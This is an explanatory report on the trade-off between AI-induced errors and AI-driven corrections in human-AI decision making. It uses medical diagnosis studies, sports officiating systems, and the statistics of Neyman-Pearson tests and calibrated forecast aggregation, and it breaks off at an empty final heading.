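# Trade-offs between preventing AI-induced errors and enabling AI-driven corrections

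## What are AI-induced errors and AI-driven corrections?

An AI-induced error is a judgment that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. An AI-driven correction is a judgment that the person would have got wrong alone but gets right with the AI's help. Researchers have found both in medical diagnosis, false news detection and sports officiating, often within the same group of people using the same system. The two are worth studying together because a safeguard against bad advice may also keep good advice from having any effect.

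A study of ear disease shows how the counting works. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave 13 doctors (three professors of otology and ten residents) the same 100 photographs of eardrums. The doctors classified each as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the photographs again, in a new order and with an AI's diagnosis beside each. This gave 1,300 pairs of diagnoses, each of which falls into one of four cells.

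| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 787 | 46 |
| Wrong alone | 384 | 83 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Two rates describe this change. The harm rate is the share of cases the person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the AI. Here it was 46 of 833, or 5.5%. The correction rate is the share of cases the person would have got wrong alone but gets right with the AI. Here it was 384 of 467, or 82%. The other 83 cases are missed corrections, meaning errors that remained despite the AI's help.

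### How the two rates add up

Write p for the person's accuracy alone. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × harm rate.

This identity follows from counting cases and needs no assumptions about psychology or statistics. The first term is the fraction of all cases that the AI corrects, and the second is the fraction in which it introduces an error. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the identity for language models that revise an existing answer, but it also holds when the first answer comes from a person.

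A person who is right 90% of the time gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. An AI with a harm rate of 2% and a correction rate of 30% turns 18 of the right answers wrong and 30 of the wrong answers right, for a net gain of 12. If the harm rate doubles to 4%, the AI turns 36 right answers wrong and still corrects only 30, so the person gets 6 fewer cases right than they would without it. In this example, each percentage point of harm cancels nine points of correction, because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

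If a person working alone is right with probability p, the AI's correction rate must be p/(1 − p) times its harm rate to break even. That ratio is 3 for a person who is right 75% of the time and 19 for one who is right 95% of the time. An AI with fixed rates can therefore improve a trainee's accuracy but reduce an expert's. Because the correction rate cannot exceed 100%, a harm rate above 1 in 19 (about 5.3%) guarantees a net loss for a person who is right 95% of the time.

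One of Reitich's experiments illustrates that limit. The language model Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems alone. When it was given solutions from a second model, Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 of its right answers to wrong ones. Correcting all 81 errors would still not have offset the 114 new ones. With the roles swapped, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones.

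Many studies publish only the net change in correct answers, so the numbers of AI-induced errors and AI-driven corrections are unknown. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians answer four questions about a patient with chest pain, consult the language model GPT-4, and revise their answers if they wished. Among the 25 who saw a white male actor play the patient, correct answers rose from 47 to 65 out of 100. That change could come from 18 corrections and no new errors, or from 53 corrections and 35 new errors. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the averages cannot rule it out.

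### Harm as a share of what?

Papers divide the spoiled judgments by different totals. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, limit harm as a share of the cases the person had right, which is the harm rate defined above. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, average it over all cases. For the person with 90% accuracy the difference is small: 18 spoiled judgments are 2% of 900 and 1.8% of 1,000. For weaker performers the gap widens, and it can even reverse a comparison. In the ear study the AI's help went with 15 spoiled diagnoses among the professors' 300 (5%) and 20 among the junior residents' 500 (4%), so the professors look worse off. But the professors had 236 right answers to lose and the junior residents only 272. As harm rates,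 the figures are 6.4% and 7.4%, and now the juniors look worse off. (With counts this small, neither ordering is secure.)

Harm rates are sometimes calculated from a third total, the number of diagnoses that changed. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 doctors on videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The abstract reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. But the paper's tables show that the 9% is 11 of the 122 diagnoses that changed, and it covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Of the 710 diagnoses that were right at first, 31 ended up wrong, a harm rate of 4.4%, or about half the figure in the abstract.

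The field's usual terms don't correspond exactly to these rates either. Most experiments use the terms over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the measures fragmented. Two ratios in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) come closer: how often people fix an initial error when the AI is right, and how often they keep a right judgment when the AI is wrong. These ratios measure how well a person handles advice, while the harm rate also depends on how often the advice is bad. If an AI errs on 1 in 100 of the cases a person had right, and the person always follows it, the person resists none of the bad advice but the harm rate is only 1%. Some harm also occurs when the advice is right, as it was in 11 of the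 31 spoiled diagnoses that Roser and colleagues counted.

### Compared with what?

Both rates are counterfactual because they compare a person's decision with the one that person would have made on the same case without the AI. Nobody can observe that unaided decision once the person has seen the AI's answer. An earlier, unaided answer can be a rough substitute, as the ear study shows. In 33 of the 46 diagnoses that changed from right to wrong, the AI had agreed with the doctor's original, correct answer. Its agreement is very unlikely to have caused the change, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the doctors' own inconsistency over three months. That leaves 13 errors that the AI may have caused, or 1.6% of the initially correct answers instead of 5.5%. The same inconsistency presumably inflates the correction rate too, because some doctors who erred the first time would have done better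 on a second look without help.

Even a first answer that a person gives before seeing anything from the AI may not be a clean baseline, because the prospect of review may change it. This seems to have happened in professional tennis, where players can challenge an official's call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in matches with and without that right of challenge. When players could challenge, the share of balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line that officials wrongly called "in" was 8.6 percentage points higher, and the share landing up to 20 mm inside that they wrongly called "out" was 4.1 points lower. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so the comparison is not an experiment, but a similar shift appears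 within matches after an official is publicly overruled.

The baseline is even harder to define in a conversation, because a person may name the right diagnosis in the first exchange with a chatbot and drop it in the third. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose whether a person counts as having been right if they had the answer in the current round, in both of the last two rounds, or at any point so far. The harm rate for the same conversations depends on which rule the user chooses.

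### Two meanings of complementarity

The word "complementarity" is also used in two senses. In the standard sense, a person and an AI achieve complementarity when together they make fewer errors than either makes alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) sets out this definition formally. Both papers by Noorani and colleagues instead use the word to mean the recovery of right answers that the person missed, which is correction in this report's terms.

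An AI can help people correct many of their errors without producing complementarity in the standard sense. In the ear study, doctors corrected 82% of their errors with the AI's help, but none of the three groups of doctors matched the 95% accuracy the AI achieved alone on the photographs. Complementarity in the standard sense also doesn't require good performance. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and a poor AI can satisfy it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone.

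### Ways to intervene

How an AI enters the decision affects which errors it can cause. The ear doctors saw the AI's diagnosis as advice and could ignore it. In the design that Straitouri and colleagues study, the AI narrows the options to a short list, and the person must choose from it. This corrects errors by removing tempting wrong answers, but it causes an error when the list leaves out the right answer that the person would have picked.

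Other systems overrule human decisions, as Hawk-Eye does in tennis. In 2026, Major League Baseball began to let players appeal an umpire's ball or strike call to an automated system, which reversed 54% of the challenged calls in its first season (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). That figure covers only the calls players chose to challenge, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong calls that were corrected. A wrong call that nobody appeals is a missed correction, but the figure doesn't include it.

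Finally, an AI can flag a case for review. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They compared it with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. People who received correct advice against their own view adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

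Such results are easier to compare as operating points, the pairs of harm rate and correction rate that a system's settings produce. Based on the averages Berger and colleagues report, advice has a harm rate of roughly 4% and a correction rate of roughly 23%, assuming nothing changes where the person and the AI agree. Review by a second person has rates of roughly 10% and 48%, so it corrects about twice as many errors but spoils more than twice as many right answers. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the extra corrections outweighed the extra harm, and review was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

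### The frontier

Two operating points like these do not establish a trade-off, because a third procedure might correct as many errors as review does while introducing as few as advice does. The trade-off lies along the frontier, the set of operating points at which corrections cannot rise without harm rising too, given the information available. A system short of its frontier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

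The ear doctors could have corrected more of their errors with little or no increase in AI-induced ones. They corrected 384 of their 467 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that if they had copied the AI's answer on every photograph, they would have corrected at least 434 errors and changed at most 48 right answers to wrong ones.

Correction does not always come with visible harm, either. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, made before and after help from a language model, in which physicians corrected 435 of 872 errors and changed none of 808 right answers to wrong ones. The radiologists in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, who read brain scans with an AI's help, corrected a much larger share of their errors, 104 of 114,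 but changed 24 of 386 right answers to wrong ones. These two results cannot be combined into a trade-off frontier, because they concern different tasks, doctors and models, and each gives only one operating point. Evidence about the trade-off has to come from changing the settings of one system and measuring the rates of both corrections and new errors, or from mathematics.

Switching the AI off reduces both the harm rate and the correction rate to zero, while handing it every decision brings all of its corrections and all of its mistakes. The useful options lie between these extremes, where it is an open question whether reducing AI-induced errors must increase missed corrections, and vice versa.

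## Does preventing errors limit corrections when the AI can overrule a person?

The question has an exact answer in the simplest setting, where a task has two possible answers and the AI has the final say. The person answers first, and the AI keeps that answer or switches it to the other one. Electronic review in tennis ("in" or "out") and challenges in baseball ("ball" or "strike") work this way. Switching always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so the harm rate is the share of the person's right answers that the AI switches, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it switches.

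When an AI decides whether to overrule a person, it is effectively running a hypothesis test, which rejects a default claim (the null hypothesis) only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the person is right, and rejecting it means overruling them. An AI-induced error is a type I error (rejecting a true null hypothesis), and a missed correction is a type II error (failing to reject a false one).

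Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out the best tests of this kind in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They wrote that the two errors "can rarely be eliminated completely", and compared the choice between them to a court's choice between convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Their tests are rules of behaviour that keep errors infrequent in the long run but do not guarantee a correct result in any single case. They argued that mathematics could minimise one risk for a given level of the other, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance the two.

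### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Suppose a hospital sets a harm cap, an upper limit on the harm rate, of 5%. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the rule for overruling answers that corrects the largest share of errors possible within that cap, given the AI's evidence. For each case, the AI should compute a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable its evidence is if the person is wrong than if the person is right. It should overrule the cases with ratios above a threshold, which the hospital should lower until the harm rate reaches the cap.

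In symbols, let f₀(x) be the probability density of the evidence x when the person is right, and f₁(x) its density when the person is wrong. The rule is

overrule when f₁(x) / f₀(x) > k,

where k is the number that makes the harm rate equal to the cap.

The proof is short. Call this rule R and compare it with any rival rule S that also respects the cap. Set aside the cases that both rules overrule, since these add the same harm and the same corrections to each. R uses up the whole cap and S uses no more than that, so the cases that only R overrules carry at least as much harm as the cases that only S overrules. Each case that only R overrules has a ratio above k, so together these cases yield at least k points of correction for every point of harm. Each case that only S overrules has a ratio of k or less, so these yield at most k points. Writing H for harm and C for corrections,

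C(only R) ≥ k × H(only R) ≥ k × H(only S) ≥ C(only S),

and adding back the shared cases leaves R with at least as many corrections as S.

Someone packing a bag with a weight limit reasons the same way, taking the goods worth most per kilogram first. But evidence may have only a few levels of strength, so a simple cutoff may not meet the cap exactly. Suppose an AI gives only a strong alarm, a weak alarm or no alarm. Strong alarms occur on 2% of the person's right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and weak alarms on 6% and 30%. With a 5% cap on the harm rate, overruling on strong alarms alone leaves three points unused, while overruling on both kinds gives a harm rate of 8%. The best rule overrules on every strong alarm and a randomly chosen half of the weak ones, for a harm rate of 5% and a correction rate of 45%.

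A hospital might well dislike such a randomized rule, because two patients with identical evidence could get different answers. But randomness makes the best rule much easier to find. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, studied systems that either answer a case or pass it to a human expert. They proved that finding the best rule without randomness is NP-hard when the expert can take only a limited share of the cases, meaning no known method solves every such problem quickly.

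### An example with a normal signal

Suppose the AI's evidence is a single number that tends to be higher when the person is wrong. The number follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1, and its mean is 0 when the person is right and d when the person is wrong. The larger d is, the better the AI can tell right answers from wrong ones. Given equal numbers of each, it could sort 77% of them correctly with d = 1.5 and 89% with d = 2.5.

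The likelihood ratio for a signal x is exp(dx − d²/2), which rises with x, so the lemma's rule is to overrule whenever the signal exceeds some threshold t. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

harm rate = 1 − Φ(t) and correction rate = 1 − Φ(t − d).

A 5% cap puts the threshold at t = 1.645, a 1% cap at 2.326, and a 0.1% cap at 3.090. The table gives the resulting correction rates and, for a person who is right 90% of the time, the net change in right answers per 1,000 cases if the AI uses the full cap.

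| Harm cap | Correction rate, d = 1.5 | Net change per 1,000 | Correction rate, d = 2.5 | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | −1 | 80% | +35 |
| 1% | 20% | +11 | 57% | +48 |
| 0.1% | 6% | +5 | 28% | +27 |

Within each column of correction rates, a tighter cap means fewer corrections, but moving to a column with a higher d can reduce both kinds of error at once. Going from an AI with d = 1.5 and a 5% cap to one with d = 2.5 and a 1% cap cuts harm by four-fifths and raises the correction rate from 44% to 57%. A comparison of an old system with a new one may therefore show no trade-off, even though each system has one.

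The threshold for a given cap doesn't depend on d. Neyman and Pearson found the same in an example with normal distributions, where one cutoff was best against every alternative with a higher mean. A designer who knows how the signal is distributed when people are right can therefore enforce the cap without knowing how it is distributed when they are wrong, although the resulting number of corrections does depend on d.

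An AI that overrules people is a detector of human error whose alarms take effect automatically. Plotting its correction rate against its harm rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the standard graph of a detector's true detection rate against its false alarm rate. So in a two-answer task, the frontier is the ROC curve of the best error detector that the available evidence allows.

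The slope of that curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. For d = 1.5, the slope is 3.8 at a harm rate of 5%, 10.6 at 1% and 33 at 0.1%. Each further reduction in harm therefore prevents more corrections than the last. A small drop in the harm rate lowers the correction rate by about 4 times as much at a harm rate of 5%, and by 33 times as much at 0.1%.

### The most accurate threshold

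A designer who cares only about accuracy needs no cap. If a person is right 90% of the time, they are more likely wrong than right only when the evidence is more than nine times as probable if they are wrong as if they are right. The most accurate rule is therefore to overrule them when this likelihood ratio exceeds 9. In general, the break-even ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person is right.

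With d = 1.5, the threshold is 2.21, the harm rate is 1.3% and the correction rate is 24%. In 1,000 cases, the AI corrects about 24 errors and causes about 12, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91.2%.

A 5% cap makes no difference to this rule, because its harm rate is already well below 5%. If a designer made the AI overrule the person more often until it reached the cap, the AI would correct 44 errors and cause 45, leaving the person slightly less accurate than with no AI. A 1% cap does restrict the rule, but it lowers the net gain only from 11.7 to 11.4 right answers per 1,000, because overruling in the excluded cases would have spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed. A 0.1% cap also excludes cases in which overruling would have fixed clearly more answers than it spoiled, and it loses more than half of the gain.

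Whether a cap binds also depends on the person. For someone who is right 75% of the time, the most accurate rule overrules at a ratio of 3, with a harm rate of 6.9%, a correction rate of 51% and a net gain of 75 right answers per 1,000. Even the 5% cap binds for this person, though it reduces the net gain by only about 2 right answers per 1,000. The 1% cap reduces it by 31, but had little effect on the net gain for someone who is right 90% of the time. A hospital that chose a strict cap to suit its specialists and applied it to all staff would miss many corrections of its trainees' errors.

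These calculations count every error equally. Someone who thought it worse to cause an error than to leave one uncorrected would choose a higher threshold.

### When the trade-off is forced

Preventing harm necessarily reduces corrections when two conditions hold. The first is that the evidence overlaps, meaning that the same signals occur both when the person is right and when the person is wrong. Without overlap, the AI could correct every error and introduce none. With very little overlap (d = 6), a threshold of 3 gives a harm rate of 0.13% and a correction rate of 99.87%. The second condition is that the cap on harm binds, meaning that it rules out the threshold a designer aiming for accuracy would choose.

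In real tasks, the evidence can look much the same whether the AI or the person is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a rule that chose between the AI's answer and the human answer on each item based on how confident each was, with confidence statistically adjusted to match actual accuracy. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so a rule that picked out exactly those items would have beaten the AI alone by 8.9 percentage points. The actual rule beat it by 0.4 points. Confidence was evidently a poor guide to who was right, although richer evidence might have separated the cases better.

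A system can also fall short of its frontier by using its evidence badly. In an early example, Neyman and Pearson tested whether measurements varied more than expected, using five observations from a population with a known mean and allowing a false rejection 1% of the time. When the true spread was twice the expected one, the best test missed the excess 42% of the time. A common alternative missed it 49% of the time because it measured the spread around the sample's average and ignored the known mean.

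Some pairs of targets cannot both be met, even on the frontier. Correcting at least 75% of errors with a harm rate of at most 5% requires d to be at least 2.32, so an AI with d = 1.5 cannot do it at any threshold. Rava and Gang (2026) make the same point about classification in general in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*. If two classes overlap enough, even perfect knowledge of both distributions might not be enough to meet limits on both errors, unless the rule can leave some cases undecided. They illustrate this with records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A rule that had to classify everyone, with one error capped at 25%, mostly met that cap across 1,000 random splits of the data, but the other error was well above 25%.

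Sports bodies have had to set such thresholds in public. In cricket, an umpire may have to judge whether a ball that struck the batter's leg would otherwise have hit the stumps, the wooden posts behind the batter. A tracking system predicts the ball's path, but it reverses a "not out" decision only if more than half the ball would have hit the target zone. In closer cases, the umpire's decision stands. Anil Kumble, who headed the committee responsible for the rule, said the rule was meant to correct clear errors while keeping the umpire as the decision maker, since the technology involves prediction. *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* (Muthu, 2021) reports that in 2021 the committee raised the top of the zone by the height of the bails, the small pieces of wood that rest on the stumps. This change made more "not out" decisions reversible but kept the margin.

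Baseball appears to have no such margin, according to *Automated Balls and Strikes*, a page from Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires. The tracking technology has a margin of error, according to NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained*, so the evidence for balls and strikes must overlap near the edge of the strike zone. But the challenge rules make a low threshold easier to defend. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* states that each team starts a game with two challenges and loses the right to challenge after two failures, which gives players a reason to challenge calls that look wrong. Blum reported that the system reversed 54% of challenged calls. If those reversals were correct, umpires were right on only 46% of these calls, and the most accurate threshold for the likelihood ratio was 46/54, or about 0.85, compared with 9 for a person who is right 90% of the time.

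Cricket teams also choose which decisions to review, so accuracy alone may not justify cricket's margin. The justification may have to depend largely on Kumble's other reason, preserving the umpire's role.

The definition of an error can change too. Baseball gave its system an exact strike zone, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, measured over the middle of home plate. Umpire Scorecards now grades umpires against that zone, reasoning that a zone used to overturn calls has become the working definition of a strike. This settles where the zone is, which removes one source of apparent harm but not measurement error at the zone's edge.

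### More than two answers

When a task has many possible answers, detecting an error is not enough to correct it. Suppose the AI's evidence gives each of five diagnoses a 20% chance, and the doctor has named one of them. The doctor is 80% likely to be wrong, but replacing the diagnosis with any one of the other four is as likely to cause an error as to correct one. If the AI replaces one wrong answer with another, the case counts as a missed correction, because the person would have been wrong anyway.

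The argument behind the lemma still works with one change. The AI should find the most probable alternative to the person's answer and overrule when the probability of that alternative, divided by the probability that the person is right, exceeds a threshold. The frontier now lies below the error detector's ROC curve. For example, if the AI with d = 1.5 detects 44% of errors under a 5% cap and finds the right replacement for 70% of those, regardless of signal strength, its correction rate is 31%.

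A classifier that chooses among more than two answers can also have more than one error cap. A hospital might want one cap on missed cancers and another on missed infections. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, studied classifiers with a separate cap for each true class. There may be no rule that satisfies several caps at once, whereas some rule always satisfies a single cap when there are two classes. If the caps can all be met, the best rule, under suitable conditions, multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight and picks the answer with the largest product. Tian and Feng's algorithms search for weights that meet the caps and report when the caps appear to conflict.

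Such conflicts arise from limits on the final errors, which include errors people made themselves. Limits that apply only to harm can never conflict, however many there are, because an AI that never overrules anyone meets all of them, though it also corrects no errors.

Charusaie and Samadi extended the lemma to this setting. Their system can give any possible answer or hand the case to the person, and a designer can limit particular errors or how often the system hands cases over. The system scores each option by combining its expected accuracy with its effect on these limits, then picks the highest-scoring one. It may break ties at random.

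### Enforcing a harm cap with limited data

The lemma assumes that the distribution of the AI's evidence is known exactly, both when people are right and when they are wrong, but designers have only past cases. Neyman-Pearson classification, a branch of machine learning, uses such cases to learn a rule that minimises one error while keeping the other under a cap. Scott and Nowak (2005) developed much of its theory in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*. Because an unlucky sample can mislead any method, they could guarantee only that, with high probability, a learned rule roughly meets the cap and comes close to minimising the other error.

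They also pointed out an advantage of caps over the main alternative, which is to assign a penalty to each error and minimise the total. Minimising the total requires knowing how common each class is, and a sample can give a badly wrong estimate. Patients at a cancer research institution, for example, have cancer far more often than the general population. To enforce a cap on the harm rate, a designer needs only cases that people got right without the AI, and the AI's signal on each. The designer doesn't need to know how common each class is or how often people are wrong.

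Setting the threshold so that the AI would have overruled 5% of those cases does not reliably keep its true error rate below 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 artificial datasets of 1,000 cases each, with normal signals like those above and d = 2. Only about half of the resulting rules had a true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which estimates the error by averaging over several subsets of the data, did no better. Both methods set the estimated error rate at the cap, so chance puts the true rate above it about as often as below.

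Their remedy is to aim lower by a calculated amount. The designer sets aside n cases that people got right and that played no part in training the AI, ranks them by the AI's signal, and uses the kth-lowest signal as the threshold. The true harm rate can exceed the cap α only if at least k of the n signals lie below the level that a share 1 − α of all right answers fall under. Each signal does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the cap is at most

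Σ (n choose j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

The designer picks the smallest k that brings this chance down to a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. The method works with any AI that produces a score, because the calculation assumes nothing about how good the score is.

Even the strictest choice, k = n, can guarantee a cap only if there are enough cases. With a 5% tolerance, a 5% cap needs at least 59 cases, a 1% cap needs 299, and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killing, where the priority was to limit the share of killings missed, but only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Setting aside half of those leaves 30, which is too few to guarantee a cap below 7.4%, even with a 10% tolerance. A hospital that wanted a separate harm cap for each doctor or each rare disease could easily have the same problem.

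A small sample also reduces the share of errors the AI corrects. With 59 cases, the threshold is the highest of the 59 signals, and the true harm rate averages 1 in 60, or 1.7%. At that harm rate, an AI with d = 1.5 corrects about 26% of errors instead of the 44% that a 5% cap allows in principle. With 500 cases, the average harm rate is 3.4%, and the correction rate at that point is about 37%. Part of the apparent trade-off between preventing harm and correcting errors therefore comes from uncertainty about how much harm a threshold causes, and more data can reduce that part.

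More data from the old setting won't help if conditions change. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) stress that a rule can stay within its cap on the population that supplied the data and exceed it on another. Suppose a new scanner raises the AI's signal by 0.5 on cases that doctors get right. With the threshold still at 1.645, the harm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. Kalan and colleagues' procedure combines a small sample from the new setting with a larger one from the old. It does better than using the small sample alone when the two settings are related, and about as well when they are not.

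People's behavior can change as well as the equipment. In Almog and colleagues' data, tennis officials called 49.0% of balls "in" when Hawk-Eye could overrule them, compared with 42.8% when it could not. A threshold based on their earlier calls would therefore have been set using a different mix of right answers.

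## What must an AI know to correct people without making them worse?

The likelihood-ratio rule for overruling a person requires knowing how probable the AI's evidence is when that person is wrong and when they are right. Many AI systems provide much less information than this. At best they are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true. Calibration measures how reliable the AI is on its own, but not whether it is right when a person disagrees with it.

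Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no questions, an AI's calibration is not enough to combine its judgment safely with a person's, even if the person is calibrated too.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns two or more agents, human or AI, who each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. An agent acting alone answers yes if its probability is above 50%. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a single answer, for example by averaging them or following the most confident agent.

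Peng and colleagues call a strategy "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent on every possible set of cases. They call it "non-collaborative" if, ignoring ties at 50%, it always gives the same agent's answer, except perhaps when another agent is certain. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

A hospital would probably want a stronger guarantee than reliability, namely that its doctors never become less accurate than they are alone. Any strategy with that guarantee is also reliable, so it must always follow one agent. That agent must be the doctor, because the AI might be less accurate. So if an AI uses only the two probabilities to decide, and ever overrules a doctor without being certain, it will make the doctor less accurate on some possible sets of cases.

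### A calibrated AI that is wrong whenever it overrules

An example modeled on their proof shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI each judge whether 120 scans show a disease.

| Scans | AI's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Scans with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95% | 100% | 95 |
| 5 | 95% | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 25% | 20% | 5 |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI gives 100 scans a 95% probability of disease, and 95 of them show it. The doctor gives 25 scans a 20% probability, and 5 of them show it. But the AI's five false alarms are the five scans on which the two disagree. If the AI overrules the doctor on those scans because its 95% is further from 50% than the doctor's 20%, it is wrong every time. The doctor alone gets 115 scans right. Overruling the doctor reduces that to 110, a harm rate of 4.3%, and corrects nothing. Averaging the two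 probabilities gives 57.5% on those five scans, so it makes the same five errors.

In this example the strategy does worse than the doctor but no worse than the AI, which also gets 110 right. It does worse than both if we add another 120 scans with the roles swapped, so that the doctor raises the five false alarms and the AI doubts them. Following the more confident agent now gives 220 right answers out of 240, while the doctor and the AI each get 225 alone. The strategy fails in both halves because the more confident agent is wrong about every disputed scan. A rule that sided with whichever agent doubted the disease would get those scans right, but the theorem implies that it would do worse than both agents on some other set of cases.

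The general proof works the same way. If a strategy does not always follow a particular agent, it contradicts that agent on some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which the contradicted agent is right, so the strategy does worse than that agent and no better than any other. They build one such set for each agent and combine the sets. Each agent remains calibrated on the combined set, and the strategy is less accurate than every agent.

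The result applies when performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers. It does not carry over to squared error (the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome), under which averaging the agents' probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

### Overruling only when certain

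If a calibrated AI gives each case in a group a 100% probability of being positive, all of them are positive, including any that the person doubts. At 95%, one case in 20 is negative, and those negatives may all be among the few cases where the person disagrees, so the theorem has an exception for certainty but not for high confidence. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious errors, as when automated systems make line calls in tennis. Even these systems are not completely certain, because their tracking has measurement error.

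High confidence still limits the damage. Suppose a calibrated AI overrules only when it is at least 99.5% sure. It is then wrong in at most 0.5% of the cases where it is that sure, so it cannot spoil more than 0.5% of all cases. For a doctor who is right 90% of the time, that keeps the harm rate below 0.6%. Calibration alone can therefore enforce a harm cap, but it cannot ensure that corrections outnumber the errors the AI causes.

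Whether overruling the doctor helps depends partly on how often the doctor and the AI disagree. In the example, the doctor doubted only 5 of the 100 scans that the AI put at 95%, and all 5 could be the AI's mistakes. If the doctor had doubted 20 of them, overruling the doctor could have caused at most 5 errors and would have corrected at least 15.

### What the probabilities leave out

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The first applies when the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, because their probabilities can then be combined by multiplying odds. If half of all scans show the disease, the AI's 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and the doctor's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which multiply to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. The AI would then usually be right to overrule the doctor. In the example, the true figure is zero because the errors are not independent.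 Nobody can generally guarantee that a person's errors and an AI's are independent, since both may be reading the same scan.

The other way is to learn from past cases how the two parties' answers relate to the truth. Systems that learn when to defer to a person do this. When the problem is severe, a few cases can be enough. If the AI's 95% still held for scans that the doctor doubted, three negatives in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 tries.

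Sometimes a disagreement can be settled without knowing any outcomes. In the example, calibration implies that the 20 scans the AI put at 25% include five with the disease. The doctor put those 20 scans and the five disputed ones at 20%, so these 25 scans also include five with the disease. None of the disputed scans can therefore show it, and the doctor should prevail. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) develops this reasoning into a general method. Someone who knows how often each combination of calibrated forecasts occurs can guarantee doing at least as well as the best single forecaster. They may not be able to guarantee anything better, because calibration often leaves several answers possible.

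Knowing how accurate each party is helps less. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies a decision-maker who understands each source of information separately but not how the sources are correlated. With two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the best guaranteed payoff comes from using the better source and ignoring the other. In the paper's example, a drug helps Covid patients and harms flu patients. Deciding by cough alone guarantees a payoff of 8.5, deciding by fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no combination guarantees more than 8.5. With a second drug for flu, however, using cough to decide on one drug and fever on the other guarantees 17, against 15 for either symptom alone. A person and an AI could similarly divide a decision into parts if each is better at a different part.

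### Calibrating the AI to the person

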